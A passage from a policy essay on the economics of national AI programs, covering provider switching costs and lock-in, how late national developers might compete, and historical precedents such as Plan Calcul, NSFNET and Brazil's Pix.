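Stored history makes moving more expensive. A model has to process a conversation's whole history before it can continue, but a provider can keep the results in a cache and charge much less for text it has already processed. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes an experiment that sent the same history to a DeepSeek model with a full cache and an Alibaba model with an empty one:

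| Length of history | Extra cost of the first request to Alibaba, compared with staying | Alibaba's price compared with DeepSeek's, both with empty caches |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% | 46.8% lower |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% | 44.3% lower |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% | 44.2% lower |

The customer pays the extra cost of 2,529 percent only once, on the first request to the new provider. If an ordinary request to the old provider costs 1 unit, that first request costs 26.3. If each later request costs half a unit, the customer breaks even after about 52 requests. A busy agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) can make that many in an afternoon. The old provider also loses its advantage once it clears the cache.

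Switching to another AI service takes effort as well as money. In the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one person stayed with Google's Gemini for hobbies because it already had information about their love of birds, and teaching another model would be too much work. Someone whose AI agent has access to their email, calendar and bank account also has to reconnect each one after switching.

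*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies two obstacles for companies that want to switch AI suppliers. Suppliers use different formats for telling a model which tools it may use, so developers have to write adapters, and hosted memory is hard to export. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data, removes some of this work, but sign-in and model selection remain partly specific to each product. Switching can therefore become harder even as the price of tokens falls.

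García-Herrero and Dutta go further and argue that the cost of leaving an established AI system is categorically higher than the cost of changing reserve currencies. Their claim covers all the models, cloud services and chips that a country's hospitals, courts and tax offices run on. They may well be right about the chips and cloud services. The model is the easiest part to replace, though replacing it gets harder as more agents, memories and accounts depend on it.

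### Late entrants and governments with their own models

A national developer that arrives late has to offer enough to cover the customer's switching cost. Suppose an agency has 400 automated tasks, and checking each one with a new model takes two working days at $500 a day. Switching then costs $400,000. If the national model would save $100,000 a year for three years, the agency should keep its current model. If automated tests cut the checking to half a day per task, switching costs $100,000 and is worthwhile.

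New work is easier to win than existing work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, finds that users tend to stay with the first model that does a particular job well. Demirer and colleagues find that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly took use from older Sonnets, while popular releases from Google and xAI did not immediately take much use from any existing model. This fits a market in which newcomers win mostly new tasks. A national developer would do better to look for jobs that no model yet does well, such as answering calls in a neglected dialect, than to ask companies to replace a programming assistant they like.

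Such openings will become scarcer as foreign agents take on more work, so a national developer has reason to start soon. This is a weaker reason for a government to start training a large model, because others may already be doing many of the tasks by the time the model is ready.

A government can also become locked into its own model once ministers have praised it, engineers' jobs depend on it, and agencies have built services around its quirks. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that dependence on one supplier will be strongest where a product relies on a particular model's features or fine-tuning. This applies equally to public and private suppliers. If the government also requires agencies to use the model, it loses the clearest sign that they would prefer another.

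Large banks limit this problem by making models interchangeable. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between outside models, and Goldman Sachs designed its assistant to work with models from four companies. A government could likewise offer its own model as one option behind a common interface. It would replace the model when a better one came along and keep its tests, texts and index of public documents, which are useful with any model. Singh and Sengupta argue that sovereignty requires a lasting ability to check, update and correct models, which a budget for a single launch does not pay for.

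Model hosts still need to be tested even when they share an interface. Li and colleagues found that the same open-weight model can differ between hosts in speed, reliability and the length of text it accepts. A ministry that moves from a commercial host to its own machines may therefore get worse service from the same model.

Easy switching can also help sell a national service. Participants at the Washington meeting thought the freedom to change providers was the clearest advantage democracies could offer countries worried about Chinese lock-in. A small developer has even more reason to offer this freedom, since customers will be more willing to try a model they know they can leave.

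### The closest precedent for each kind of program

National AI programs differ too much for one precedent to fit them all. The table pairs each type of program with the older project shaped by the most similar causes.

| Type of program | Closest precedent | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Plan Calcul | A small home market pays to chase rivals that improve every year | Some leading AI developers publish their methods and weights |
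| Adapted language models | CII's licensed version of the American Sigma 7 computer | A national product starts from a foreign design | The adapter can change to another base within months |
| Shared research compute | NSFNET, the US research network | Public money serves researchers who could not pay for it themselves | New members made the network more useful, but new users make a computer more crowded |
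| Public inference services | Pix | A public core supports services that others build | One person's use does not make the service more useful to the next |

Plan Calcul is a better precedent for frontier training than Japan's Fifth Generation project, because CII was trying to match IBM's existing kind of product, as national developers are now trying to match existing frontier models. Japan's VLSI project is a more hopeful precedent, but it helped firms that already sold chips and were close to the leaders. South Korea's contest has some of the same competition between companies, but lacks the export sales that showed whether the Japanese firms had caught up.

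A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that calling a national data center an "AI factory" makes it no more sovereign than the French search engine Qwant, which relied on Microsoft's Bing. The comparison fits a national chatbot that sends each question to an American company, since Qwant needed Microsoft to keep answering its requests, but an adapted model on a ministry's own disks can run without anyone's continuing permission. The commentary also observes that new releases overtake model weights every quarter. Although this is a problem for a country training its own frontier model, a country that adapts other people's models benefits, since each open release can become a better base.

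García-Herrero and Dutta treat Europe's joint supercomputing program as a precedent for pooling compute, though an incomplete one. NSFNET, an older public project, ended well when private networks took over its work. A state could not hand off a supercomputer as easily, because the chips will need replacing whoever owns them. If the state rents the machines to ordinary businesses instead of lending them to researchers, the failed French cloud company Cloudwatt is the closer precedent, because those businesses can also rent from Amazon.

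Pix became useful to everyone once Brazil required the larger banks to join, because customers could then pay almost anyone. Requiring every ministry to use a public AI service would bring in users but wouldn't improve its answers. Simple questions cost little to answer. Lisbon's test chatbot gave each of 100 simultaneous users a 75-word answer every 23 seconds on ten accelerators, or about 1,565 answers per accelerator each hour. At India's price of ₹153 an hour for a stronger chip, that is about ₹0.1 an answer, or ₹0.4 if the machines are busy only 24 percent of the time. By comparison, India's government paid banks and apps about ₹0.28 for each UPI payment. But an agent working through a long file can process thousands of times as much text as a short answer requires, so a free service designed for simple questions could quickly run out of capacity.
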